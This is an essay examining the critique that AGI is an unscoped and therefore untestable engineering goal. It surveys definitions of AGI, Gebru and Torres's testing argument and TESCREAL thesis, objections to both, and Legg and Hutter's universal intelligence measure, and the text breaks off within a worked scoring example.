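# Does artificial general intelligence have a well-defined purpose? The critique of AGI as an unscoped goal

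## What AGI means, and what it is for a project to have a scope

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most or all of the intellectual tasks that people can do. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has made AGI its mission, and researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, describe it as a milestone for science and society. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres object to the goal itself. Engineers who design a bridge know what it has to carry and can check that it will. Gebru and Torres argue that AGI has no defined scope, meaning that nobody has said what it is for or under what conditions it should work, and that nobody can therefore test it for safety.

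### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term AGI is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could push rival states into an unstable arms race. By AGI he meant systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to gather general knowledge and draw conclusions from it. They would be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. He had specific jobs in mind, including running a mine or a factory, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. The systems would not have to be conscious or have any ability that their application didn't strictly need.

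The term reached computer science by another route. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates his suggestion to 2001. It also quotes Gubrud's definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes the definition look more open-ended than it was.

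In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that some researchers in the late 1990s thought their colleagues were spending too much effort on single tasks. The standard example was Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. The new name, "AGI", was a response to this complaint and referred to the older goal of a broadly capable machine. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time, remembers the term as disparaging everyone else's work, and notes that several of the supposedly narrow projects later helped advance the whole field.

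The people who popularised the term deliberately left out a fixed task, to distinguish their work from systems built for one. Goertzel never took "general" literally, though. He considers the word one of the term's weak points, because every real system will have limits and handle some kinds of problem better than others.

### What the builders say they are building

OpenAI's best-known definition of AGI is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It dates from April 2018, when The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported on the company's new Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. Google DeepMind has used more than one standard. Its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), concerns a level of ability it calls "Exceptional AGI", while Burnell and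 colleagues take the whole of human cognition as their target. The table lists these alongside the description in Goertzel and Pennachin's book.

| Definition | What the system can do | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Goertzel and Pennachin's book | Solve varied complex problems in varied contexts and learn to solve new ones unknown when it was built, with some self-understanding and self-control | None given |
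| OpenAI's Charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | "Humans", with no further detail |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Perform a wide range of non-physical tasks | The 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Burnell and colleagues | Show all the cognitive capabilities that people have, in ten groups such as memory, reasoning and social cognition | A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education |

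A system could easily meet one of these descriptions and fail another. Suppose a program learned new skills as readily as a bright school-leaver but was only a little better than average at anything. It would fit Goertzel and Pennachin's description and do respectably on Burnell and colleagues' tests, but it would fall short of OpenAI's definition, since employers mostly pay for skills well above the average. Another program might use what it learned in training to do most paid office work better than the staff, but be unable to learn anything new after its release. It might meet OpenAI's definition but would not fit Goertzel and Pennachin's description.

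Definitions of AGI differ widely. In *Position*, also from Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) examined nine definitions of AGI or something close to it, then drew up a scale of performance on which to place them. Legg's early description, a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, best fits the level they call "Competent", at or above the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. They placed OpenAI's definition at "Virtuoso", the 99th percentile. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had claimed that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGIs, a view that Morris and colleagues placed at "Emerging", equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.

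Definitions of AGI also differ on whether it must do physical work. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. A later test, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to enter a stranger's house and make coffee. Mitchell says common definitions dropped the physical world once it became obvious that machines would go on struggling to handle objects. Morris and colleagues also observe that robots lag behind software, and they do not require physical ability for AGI. Read literally, the Charter's phrase "economically valuable work" covers plumbing and nursing, but Morris and colleagues doubted that OpenAI meant to include such work, because the company had closed its robotics division in 2021.

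Two papers from 2026 offer an explanation for why the definitions vary. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the definitions used at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as fitted to each company's plans and account of the risks. Similarly, *Pathways to AGI* (2026) says a company tends to define AGI by what its best model does well. These are interpretations of the companies' motives, and the technical disagreements above would exist without those motives. But OpenAI has at least not kept to one definition. On another page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, it wrote of "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work or autonomy. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated the mission in *Our principles* but gave no definition.

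### How an engineering project gets its bounds

A passenger lift is an ordinary example of a project with a scope. Its purpose is to carry people between the floors of a building, for the benefit of those who live or work there. Its specification lists requirements exact enough to check, such as carrying eight people or 630 kilograms, travelling at one metre per second, stopping level with the floor, and gripping the rails if the car moves too fast. The designers also fix its operating conditions: indoors, within a certain temperature range, on a certain power supply, and with servicing at set intervals. The lift's scope is the combination of these limits on its tasks, inputs and operating conditions, so hoisting girders is outside it.

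An inspector can test the lift against its limits because they are written down. Before the lift opens, the inspector loads the car beyond its rated weight and checks the brake, then trips the speed governor and checks that the safety gear holds. Passing these tests supports the claim that this lift is safe for eight people in this building. The tests don't show that it is safe for twenty, so the designers fit a sensor that keeps an overloaded car from leaving the floor.

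Software that learns from examples can have bounds too. For example, a call centre might buy a speech recogniser to transcribe telephone calls in Danish. No engineer writes down how the program should tell one vowel from another, but the buyer can still require that it get no more than five words in a hundred wrong for adult speakers on an ordinary line. Testers can check this by running the program on recordings it was not trained on and comparing the output with transcripts by people. If someone uses the program on small children in a noisy kitchen, the error figure no longer applies, but the program will go on producing plausible text unless the developers add an equivalent of the lift's overload sensor. A recogniser like this is a bounded system, one built for a stated task in a stated context. Morris and colleagues use much the same idea when they define "narrow" AI by a "clearly scoped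 task or set of tasks".

### Definition, scope and purpose are separate matters

People arguing about AGI tend to confuse three questions. The first is whether AGI has a definition, so that people could tell whether they had it. The second is whether it has a scope, meaning limits on its uses and conditions. The third is whether it has a purpose, meaning what it is for and whom it is for. For the lift, the answer to all three is yes, which makes it easy to overlook that the questions are different.

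A general-purpose computer has an exact definition but no fixed use. The maker of a processor publishes what every instruction does, and anyone can check whether a given chip does it. The chip also has operating conditions, such as a range of voltages and temperatures. The same machine can run a payroll, a game or a missile, and the buyer decides which. The maker tests that the instructions work, but whoever writes the payroll program has to check that it calculates pay correctly.

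Everyone understands what a cure for cancer would be for and who would benefit, but nobody can write its specification, because cancer is many diseases and the treatment that would deal with all of them, if one exists, is unknown. Researchers therefore take on smaller projects, such as developing one drug for one type of tumour at one stage, and judge the drug by how much longer patients live. Each of these projects has a specification and a scope, which the larger goal lacks, but the larger goal is still the reason for doing them.

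AGI has too many definitions, and most of them are loose. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that OpenAI's definition doesn't specify which tasks count or what "most" means. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, since people differ in schooling, culture and the tools available to them. This looseness has had practical effects. In 2023, researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, both sides of the dispute largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed on whether it counted as AGI.

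At the launch of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said that it no longer triggered contract terms, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) took this as an admission that AGI had become a marketing term.

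A vague term can still be given a test. Burnell and colleagues propose giving AI systems and a sample of people the same tasks and comparing their results for each cognitive faculty. They concede that good tests are scarce for several faculties, including learning, attention and social cognition, and they warn against drawing conclusions too quickly even from a top score on everything. Further work could address these problems, and an objection to AGI that rested only on the lack of an agreed definition would weaken as the tests improved. Such an objection might also oversimplify AGI. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) caution in *Unsocial Intelligence* that sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating AGI as a more uniform idea than it is.

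Scope is harder to supply because a general intelligence has no closed list of tasks. Morris and colleagues write that it is "impossible to enumerate the full set of tasks" such an intelligence could do, and conclude that any test of AGI would have to keep growing. They do allow that developers might build an AGI and then decide not to let it act on its own, or give it more freedom in some settings than in others. Burnell and colleagues add that anyone who deploys a system in a specific context must test it on the work it will do there. Such limits would apply to a particular use and leave the system itself as general as before.

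AGI's builders say plenty about its purpose, but most of it is very broad. OpenAI's mission is that AGI should benefit "all of humanity", which doesn't specify what the benefit is. Altman is slightly more specific in his principles, where he writes that AI should help everyone achieve their own goals and bring prosperity through new science. An OpenAI essay of 30 November 2026, summarised in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), gives human empowerment as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far it outstrips people. A computer maker could say much the same, that the machine is for whatever its owner wants to do. Gubrud's definition, by contrast, came with a purpose that alarmed him. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that even a definition with no stated purpose implies one, because choosing a measure such as economic value already means taking a view on what is worth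 building, by whom and for what.

This concerns products already in use as well as a future machine. Companies sell general-purpose models, which are AI models that perform many different tasks and have no single fixed use. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that Altman told an Amazon conference in December 2026 that at the start of the year customers had used such models for some coding but had not generally had them build entire applications, and that few people had expected AI to tackle the hardest problems in mathematics. Altman was talking about products he sells, but their range is not in doubt. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as "Emerging AGI" on their scale in 2023, so by one developer's classification the public has been using a weak form of AGI for years.

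## The argument that AGI is unscoped and so cannot be made safe

Gebru designed circuits before she worked on AI, and her objection to AGI starts from how circuit designers work. Before they put a component into a product, they read its datasheet, where the manufacturer describes its tests and the component's suitable uses. As Gebru explained in The Markup's *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a manufacturer might approve a component for railway equipment but not for life support. She found nothing like this in AI, where developers released models without saying how they had tested them. She and several colleagues proposed datasheets for training datasets. She and the researcher Margaret Mitchell then proposed "model cards", which would list the tests a developer has run on a model.

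### How the argument developed

At first Gebru objected to general models without singling out AGI. In a May 2022 talk at Stanford University, reported in Stanford HAI's *Timnit Gebru* (2022), she described "a push for generality in machine learning" and said she was totally against it. She said developers should instead work "context by context, community by community". She compared the usual order of work in AI to building a tank, putting it on the market, and only then asking whether farmers could use it.

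In February 2023, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’* (2023), Gebru asked an audience of about 150 at Stanford why anyone should try to build an "undefined system that kind of sounds like a god". She called trying to build AGI "an inherently unsafe practice" and said that AI should consist of "well-scoped, well-defined systems". She also doubted that companies could make one model do everything, and asked whether anybody would want such a model if they could.

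Gebru and Torres set out the full case in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a paper published in the online journal First Monday in April 2024. They urge researchers to work on defined tasks, for which safety protocols are possible, and to stop trying to build a system that supposedly knows everything. Jaiswal (2025) quotes the paper's central passage in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*. In that passage, Gebru and Torres argue that the pursuit of a "machine-god" has already produced systems that are "unscoped and thus unsafe". When a system is supposed to perform any task, they write, "one cannot design appropriate tests" to determine what it should and should not be used for.

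Gebru made the argument most plainly in a 2026 interview with the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies. In speech recognition, she says, the input is constrained, the output is defined, and developers know how the two should relate. ChatGPT can take any input and produce any output. She calls this a paradigm that is "never going to be safe because you don't have a well-defined task". She imagines an engineer trying to build a transport device that can carry one passenger, a hundred passengers or helicopters, and can travel by land, by sea or any other way. Nobody designs vehicles like this, because the engineer would not know what weight the axles had to bear or whether the vehicle needed a hull, and an inspector would not know what to check.

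Other critics have adopted the argument. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI*, Hao says companies present their product as "an everything machine that can do anything". On a podcast in December 2025, Hanna, a researcher at Gebru's institute, and Bender, a linguist, discussed the argument in its shortest form: "AGI is unscoped technology, and therefore an invalid engineering goal". Bender credited it to Gebru, Mitchell and others.

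Neither Gebru nor Torres numbers the steps, but their statements fit together as follows:

1. Engineers can show that a system is safe only by testing it against a stated function under stated conditions.
2. AGI, as its builders describe it, has no stated function and no stated conditions.
3. Therefore nobody can properly test AGI for safety.
4. The general-purpose models that companies build on the way to AGI have the same fault.
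5. Therefore developers should build bounded systems instead.

### Testing against a stated function

Gebru's earlier research supports the claim that safety testing needs a stated function. In *Gender Shades*, she and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini showed that commercial face-analysis software often failed on women of colour. The software's only job was to classify faces as male or female, so the researchers could mark each answer right or wrong and compare error rates between groups. If the makers had claimed only that their product was good with pictures, its failure would have been harder to show.

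Step 1 makes a stronger claim than this, though, which is that engineers cannot show safety in any other way. Gebru's example of the datasheet suggests that they sometimes can. A resistor may go into a radio, a train or a toy, and its manufacturer does not decide which. The datasheet lists its resistance and the power and temperatures it can tolerate. These ratings are useful because, within the stated limits, a resistor behaves the same way in every product, so one measurement holds for all of them.

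Step 1 should therefore say that engineers test a system either against a stated function or against properties that stay the same across uses. Gebru could accept this change and keep most of her argument, because general-purpose models do not obviously have such properties. A buyer who knows how accurately a language model answers tax questions still knows little about how it will answer somebody in distress. If researchers found measurements of a model that did hold across uses, they could write something closer to a resistor's datasheet for it, and step 1 would no longer rule out testing it.

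### "Undefined" and "unscoped" are different charges

Step 2 concerns what the builders of AGI say they are building, which the critics tend to overstate. The abstract of one of Gebru's talks, UC Davis School of Law's *#TeamHuman*, describes AGI as an undefined system that can seemingly do "any task under any circumstance". Few builders promise so much. OpenAI's Charter refers to "most" economically valuable work, and Google DeepMind's safety plan leaves out physical tasks. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an unsigned digest of Gebru and Torres's paper, lists a definition from Peter Voss, who claims to have helped coin the term. His AGI would match the mental abilities of "a smart, well-educated human", which also excludes physical abilities. The definition in Globaia's list closest to "any task under any circumstance" is from a textbook by Stuart Russell and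 Peter Norvig, which describes a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment.

The argument can still hold after this correction, because it requires only that no builder gives a closed list of tasks with the conditions for each, not that every builder promises a machine for everything. None of the definitions above includes such a list. OpenAI also doesn't specify in its Charter what equipment the system would run on or how closely people would supervise it.

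A system can have a definition and still lack a scope, but critics often call AGI "undefined" and "unscoped" as though the two words made one complaint. Globaia presents its collection of definitions as "Four builders, four different machines" and then explains why nobody can test such a system. The problem with testing would remain even if a standards committee settled the definition, which it could do in a year.

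Bender makes this point in the podcast. In 2025, researchers led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had published a new definition of AGI, and she accused them of trying to "paper over" the missing scope. Her tone is scornful, but her logic is sound. Suppose everyone accepted such a definition and a system met it. A hospital buying that system still would not know whether to let it set drug doses unless somebody had tested it on that task, with the hospital's own records and patients.

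Whether developers can respond by supplying a scope depends on which definition of AGI they use. Goertzel and Pennachin's description requires a system to solve problems that nobody knew about when it was built, so no developer can list them in advance. OpenAI's definition is easier to scope. In principle, the company could go through the occupations in an economy and specify the working conditions and tolerable errors for each task, but this would give one system many thousands of specifications.

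In that case, the critics would have to claim that nobody can run enough tests, rather than that no test is possible. This claim is weaker, and how serious it is depends on how much testing costs and how well a result on one task predicts results on others. It could still be serious, because a lift with a sensor stops when it is overloaded, whereas a model that has passed the tests for nine tenths of its tasks may answer just as fluently on the remaining tenth.

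### From "untested" to "unsafe"

Steps 1 and 2 show that nobody would have good grounds for calling an AGI safe. They don't show that it would be dangerous, just as a bridge that nobody has inspected may still stand for a century. Gebru fills this gap by putting the burden of proof on companies. In her interview with The Markup, she asks for a law that would make them prove they have assessed the impact of their products. She compares companies that avoid looking for bias to a drug maker that skips its tests for side effects so that it won't find any it would have to fix.

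If the maker must prove that a product is safe, a lack of evidence is enough to keep it off the market, as it is for a new drug. Someone who thinks critics must prove the danger can accept everything Gebru says about testing and still refuse to call AGI unsafe. So can someone who thinks the benefits of AGI justify a risk nobody has measured. This disagreement is about how much caution a society should demand, and better tests would not settle it.

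A missing scope can also harm users more directly, because they don't know which uses to avoid. Hao says, for example, that companies encourage people to talk to ChatGPT about their mental health, although it is not a licensed therapist, and that some users have been psychologically harmed. This argument does not depend on whether tests are possible in principle, so it supports a milder remedy. A developer could keep the model general but state that it is not for therapy, as a datasheet rules out use in life support, and train it to refer users who seek therapy elsewhere. The statement alone would probably do little, since people in distress do not read the documentation of a product that answers them immediately.

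### From a future AGI to present models

Steps 1 to 3 concern a machine that does not exist yet by most of its builders' definitions. Step 4 applies the same conclusion to products already on sale. It combines two claims, that current models lack a scope and that their makers' pursuit of AGI is the reason. Only the first claim bears on whether the products are safe.

The critics' argument gets no support from the fact that nobody can test a future AGI today, since the same is true of any machine before it exists. Testers can already fix one version of a present model, run it ten thousand times and count its mistakes. The critics therefore also need to claim that people use these models for such varied things that no set of tests represents the inputs they will receive. Gebru's remark about ChatGPT's unlimited inputs and outputs suggests this claim.

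Globaia cites the case of Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise academic papers, solve mathematical problems "and more". Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days, once users got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass and antisemitism. The phrase "and more" left the model's scope undefined, and the embarrassment came largely from requests that Meta had not planned for. But the advertisement also named two tasks that anyone could check, and Galactica may have been poor at those as well. The failed launch therefore may not show whether the problem was the undefined scope or the model's poor performance.

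Gebru's other main example fits her argument less well. OpenAI's Whisper transcribes and translates speech, and she objects that it has inserted invented passages into doctors' notes. Transcription is a stated task, and testers can check the output against the recording. Gebru blames the errors on building "one giant model" for many jobs. She may be right, but that is an objection to how OpenAI built the system, and it could also apply to a system with a clear scope.

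Jaiswal reports another way the fault might pass to present models. A model that is supposed to do everything needs an enormous dataset, and builders are less likely to document or understand a dataset that large, which defeats the purpose of the datasheets Gebru had proposed. Globaia gives the example of LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images used to train popular image generators. It went offline in December 2023 after the discovery of child sexual abuse material in it. This is a good reason to distrust models trained on such collections, but it applies equally to image generators, which have a much narrower purpose than chatbots.

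The remaining claim is that today's models are so general because companies are pursuing AGI. Gebru herself describes a different motive in the AI Now interview, where she says that large companies treat their data and computing power as an advantage over competitors. A company with no interest in AGI would have that motive too, and it would also like to sell one product to hospitals, law firms and schools. If these commercial reasons are enough to explain general-purpose models, companies could renounce AGI and still build them.

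### From the diagnosis to bounded systems

The earlier steps support the recommendation in step 5 only if a comparison also shows that bounded systems would serve people about as well as AGI, or that the gain in safety outweighs what people would lose. Gebru argues that bounded systems often serve people better, and cites small companies that make language tools for speakers of Māori and of Ethiopian and Ghanaian languages.

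Step 5 also has to rule out a compromise that keeps the model general but bounds each use of it. Suppose a hospital allows a general-purpose model only to draft discharge letters in English for a doctor to correct. The hospital can test the model on a thousand old letters and set a limit on errors. This use has a function, operating conditions and a test, so it satisfies step 1. Gebru could object that the model still has many abilities the hospital has not tested, and that a tired doctor may try one of them. The hospital could block other requests, and the force of the objection would then depend on how well the block works.

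Having a clear scope does not make a system good. A tank has a definite purpose and armies test it thoroughly, but Gebru advised against building one at all. She tells the AI Now Institute that her specialty, computer vision, includes "a lot of bad things", and names surveillance, face recognition and gait recognition. Engineers can specify each of these tasks, but she objects to what they are for and whom they are used against, and testing whether they work would not answer that objection.

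The argument about scope is only one of her reasons for opposing AGI. At Stanford she asked whose utopia the technology companies were promising, and she named worker exploitation and the centralisation of power as things to fight. Those objections would still apply to an AGI that passed every test.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres offer a historical explanation for why so many capable people want to build AGI if nobody can make it safe. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, writes on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the "normative framework" behind much of the pursuit of AGI is "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements that, on this account, carried the tradition into the AI industry.

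| Movement | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds radically |
| Extropianism | An early organised form of transhumanism, committed to boundless expansion |
| Singularitarianism | An AI that improves itself will soon leave human intelligence far behind |
| Cosmism | Transformed humans should spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
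| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better, and should, partly to handle AI well |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good they can |
| Longtermism | The far future matters most, because so many people could live in it |

The acronym began as a convenience. Torres recalls in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that the draft of the paper became unmanageable because each influential person belonged to several movements. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement and later helped found longtermism. Torres was also a longtermist for years before turning against the movement.

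Transhumanism is the historical link between eugenics and AGI. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving human stock by controlling who had children. According to Globaia's timeline, the biologist Julian Huxley named transhumanism in 1957 for the idea that the human species could transcend itself, and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres distinguishes this first wave of eugenics, which relied on selective breeding, from a second, which relied on genetic engineering and other new technologies. Modern transhumanism developed alongside the second wave in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

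Gebru was most struck by Goertzel, whose 2007 book with Pennachin was the first on AGI. He also wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, and she says that he wanted to create "transhuman AGI", beings that would succeed humans. Shapira's 2026 interview, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, includes a segment on the first AGI enthusiasts titled "Extropians & SL4", after a mailing list of the period, SL4. The early advocates of AGI did overlap with these movements, and Goertzel does not hide it.

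Gebru and Torres also trace who funded AGI research. According to Globaia's account of their figures, the investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to an institute founded by the singularitarian Eliezer Yudkowsky, and was an early backer of DeepMind. Open Philanthropy, a funder associated with effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million in about its first year, of which $500 million came from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist. These sums help explain how the companies got started, but they explain less about later years. Globaia also reports that Microsoft's investment in OpenAI reached $10 billion in 2023, and Microsoft could see the value of a product with 100 million users without a theory of the far future.

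The last part of the evidence concerns attitudes in these communities. As Jaiswal summarises it, the paper finds a preoccupation with IQ that goes back to the first eugenicists, and support for the work of Charles Murray, whom Gebru and Torres regard as a scientific racist. It also finds a shared story in which AGI brings either paradise or extinction. Gebru and Torres write that the ideologies drive the race "even though not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes" to them.

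### Objections to the history

The goal of AGI is older than the TESCREAL movements. Globaia's timeline includes the 1955 proposal for the workshop that launched AI as a field, which aimed at machines capable of the most advanced human thought. That was two years before Huxley's essay and more than thirty before the Extropians organised. Karen Hao, a critic of the AGI companies, told The Indian Express that AGI is basically a rebranding of the field's original goal. Gubrud, the first person known to have used the term, used it to warn about an arms race. A more defensible version of the thesis is that the movements may well have revived the goal at a time when most researchers had turned to narrower problems.

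Others object to the TESCREAL label. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether it "actually tell[s] us anything" about the people it covers. Writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh compare the thesis to a conspiracy theory and complain that it lumps together philosophies that contradict one another.

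Torres's account gives these critics some support. It puts the "accelerationists", who want AGI as fast as possible, in the same bundle as the "doomers", such as Yudkowsky, who expect it to kill everyone, so we can't tell from the label whether a TESCREAList would speed AGI up or stop it. Torres replies that the two groups want the same future, in which people become digital, colonise space and live for ever, and that they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to end in disaster. This fairly describes what some of them share, but it leaves out the disagreement that matters most to anyone deciding whether to build AGI.

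The most familiar objection is that an idea's origin does not determine its merit. Galton developed regression while studying heredity, and epidemiologists use it without endorsing his views on eugenics. Likewise, a descent from eugenics would not change how safe or useful AGI is.

Gebru and Torres can largely accept this, because their history is about how AGI became a dominant goal and what motivates people to pursue it, according to DAIR's page, and steps 1 to 5 do not include an answer to that. A reader can therefore accept either the TESCREAL thesis or the argument about testing and reject the other. The history does bear on one argument people sometimes make for AGI's merit, which is that so many brilliant researchers would not devote their careers to a mistake. That argument is weaker if many of those researchers took the goal from the same small circle and the same few funders.

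But Gebru and Torres also claim that discriminatory attitudes inherited from eugenics result in AI systems that harm marginalised groups. That claim needs evidence that the attitudes shaped the products, and racist remarks on a 1990s mailing list are not such evidence. Gebru had already given a simpler explanation in an interview with The Markup. She said that language models learn from the internet, which over-represents the views of those who have access to it and use it most. This would bias a model regardless of its makers' views on IQ.

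Some of the people Gebru criticises share the concern about testing. In the Truthdig discussion, she regrets that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, has come to fear human extinction, and she attributes this to the influence of the movements she opposes. Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues have since argued in *Science* that governments should prepare for AI systems that nobody can test safely. Their claim is narrower than hers because it concerns possible future systems, not every general-purpose model. But Bengio reached it without relying on her history of the AGI movement, and from fears she thinks are misplaced.

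## AGI as a long-run research aim

Gebru judges AGI by engineering standards. Many AI researchers regard it as a scientific goal, and scientists often pursue goals with no stated use. Physicists have spent decades looking for one theory that covers both gravity and quantum mechanics, and nobody expects them to say what the theory is for or in what conditions it should work. By the same reasoning, AI researchers may try to understand general intelligence, or reproduce it in a machine, because they want to know how it works.

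### The goal the field began with

AI's founders stated this goal in 1955, when John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon sought funding for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted to find out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace AI's "north-star goal", a single distant goal that guides the whole field, at least as far back as this workshop.

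The conjecture gives researchers a reason to build a general machine even if nobody has a use for one. A working machine would be strong evidence for the conjecture, and a failed one might show which part of intelligence its builders had not understood. The machine would be experimental apparatus for producing knowledge. It could even have operating conditions, because experimenters decide who may use their apparatus and where.

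The comparison with physics fails once AI systems are used outside research, because AI companies sell their unfinished attempts at general intelligence to the public, while physicists publish their unfinished theories in journals. Curiosity about intelligence is a good reason to build a general model, but it gives a hospital no reason to trust one. Gebru and Torres's argument about testing still applies when a hospital decides whether to use such a model.

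In 2005 the Stanford computer scientist Nils Nilsson argued in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* that researchers should take the goal of AI's founders seriously again. He wanted them to develop general systems that people could teach, instead of building a special system for each job. He also proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote him as saying that programs would have to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and that the field would measure its progress by the fraction of those jobs machines could do acceptably.

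Developers could in principle turn Nilsson's test into a specification for each job, as they could with OpenAI's definition. But the test moves the goal away from pure science, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues group it with definitions based on economic value. A scientist who wanted to know how intelligence works might learn more from a machine that reasoned like a four-year-old than from one that processed insurance claims.

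### Generality as a formula

A scientific goal has to be clear enough for researchers to know whether they are getting closer to it. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) warned that without a more precise definition of intelligence, researchers would lack reliable ways to measure progress towards generally intelligent machines. Legg and Hutter (2007) had already proposed such a definition in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected experts' informal definitions and drew out a common idea, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed each part of that idea mathematically.

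They describe every task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up on two coins and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Nobody tells the agent its goal, so it has to learn what to do from the rewards, as a dog learns a trick from treats.

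Legg and Hutter's measure adds up the agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which they treat as a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which they treat as a rule that fixes the probability of each observation and reward. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
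- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
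- Υ(π) is the agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.

The sum needs weights because there are infinitely many environments, and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests already reward people for applying this principle. When asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

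The scores match some common intuitions about generality. Deep Blue would do superbly at chess but badly in nearly every other environment, so its score would be very low. A crude program that only remembered which actions had worked before would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well people, whose brains are specialised for human senses, would score, and wondered whether some learning programs might score nearly as high.

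Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter compare their measure to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is also exact but impossible to check completely. Statisticians use many partial tests for randomness, and researchers could test intelligence the same way. The critics can't say that generality has no exact meaning, since Legg and Hutter gave it one.

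### The choice of reference machine

The weights can determine which of two agents scores higher. Suppose there are only two environments, X with a complexity of 1 and Y with a complexity of 3. Their weights are 2^(−1) = 0.5 and 2^(−3) = 0.125. Agent A earns 0.9 in X and 0.1 in Y, so its score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.4625. Agent B earns 0.5 in X and 1.0 in Y, so its score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 1.0 = 0.375. If X had a complexity of 3 and Y a complexity of 1, B would score 0.5625 and A only 0.1625.

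| Agent | Reward in X | Reward in Y | Score if X is simpler | Score if Y is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4625 | 0.1625 |
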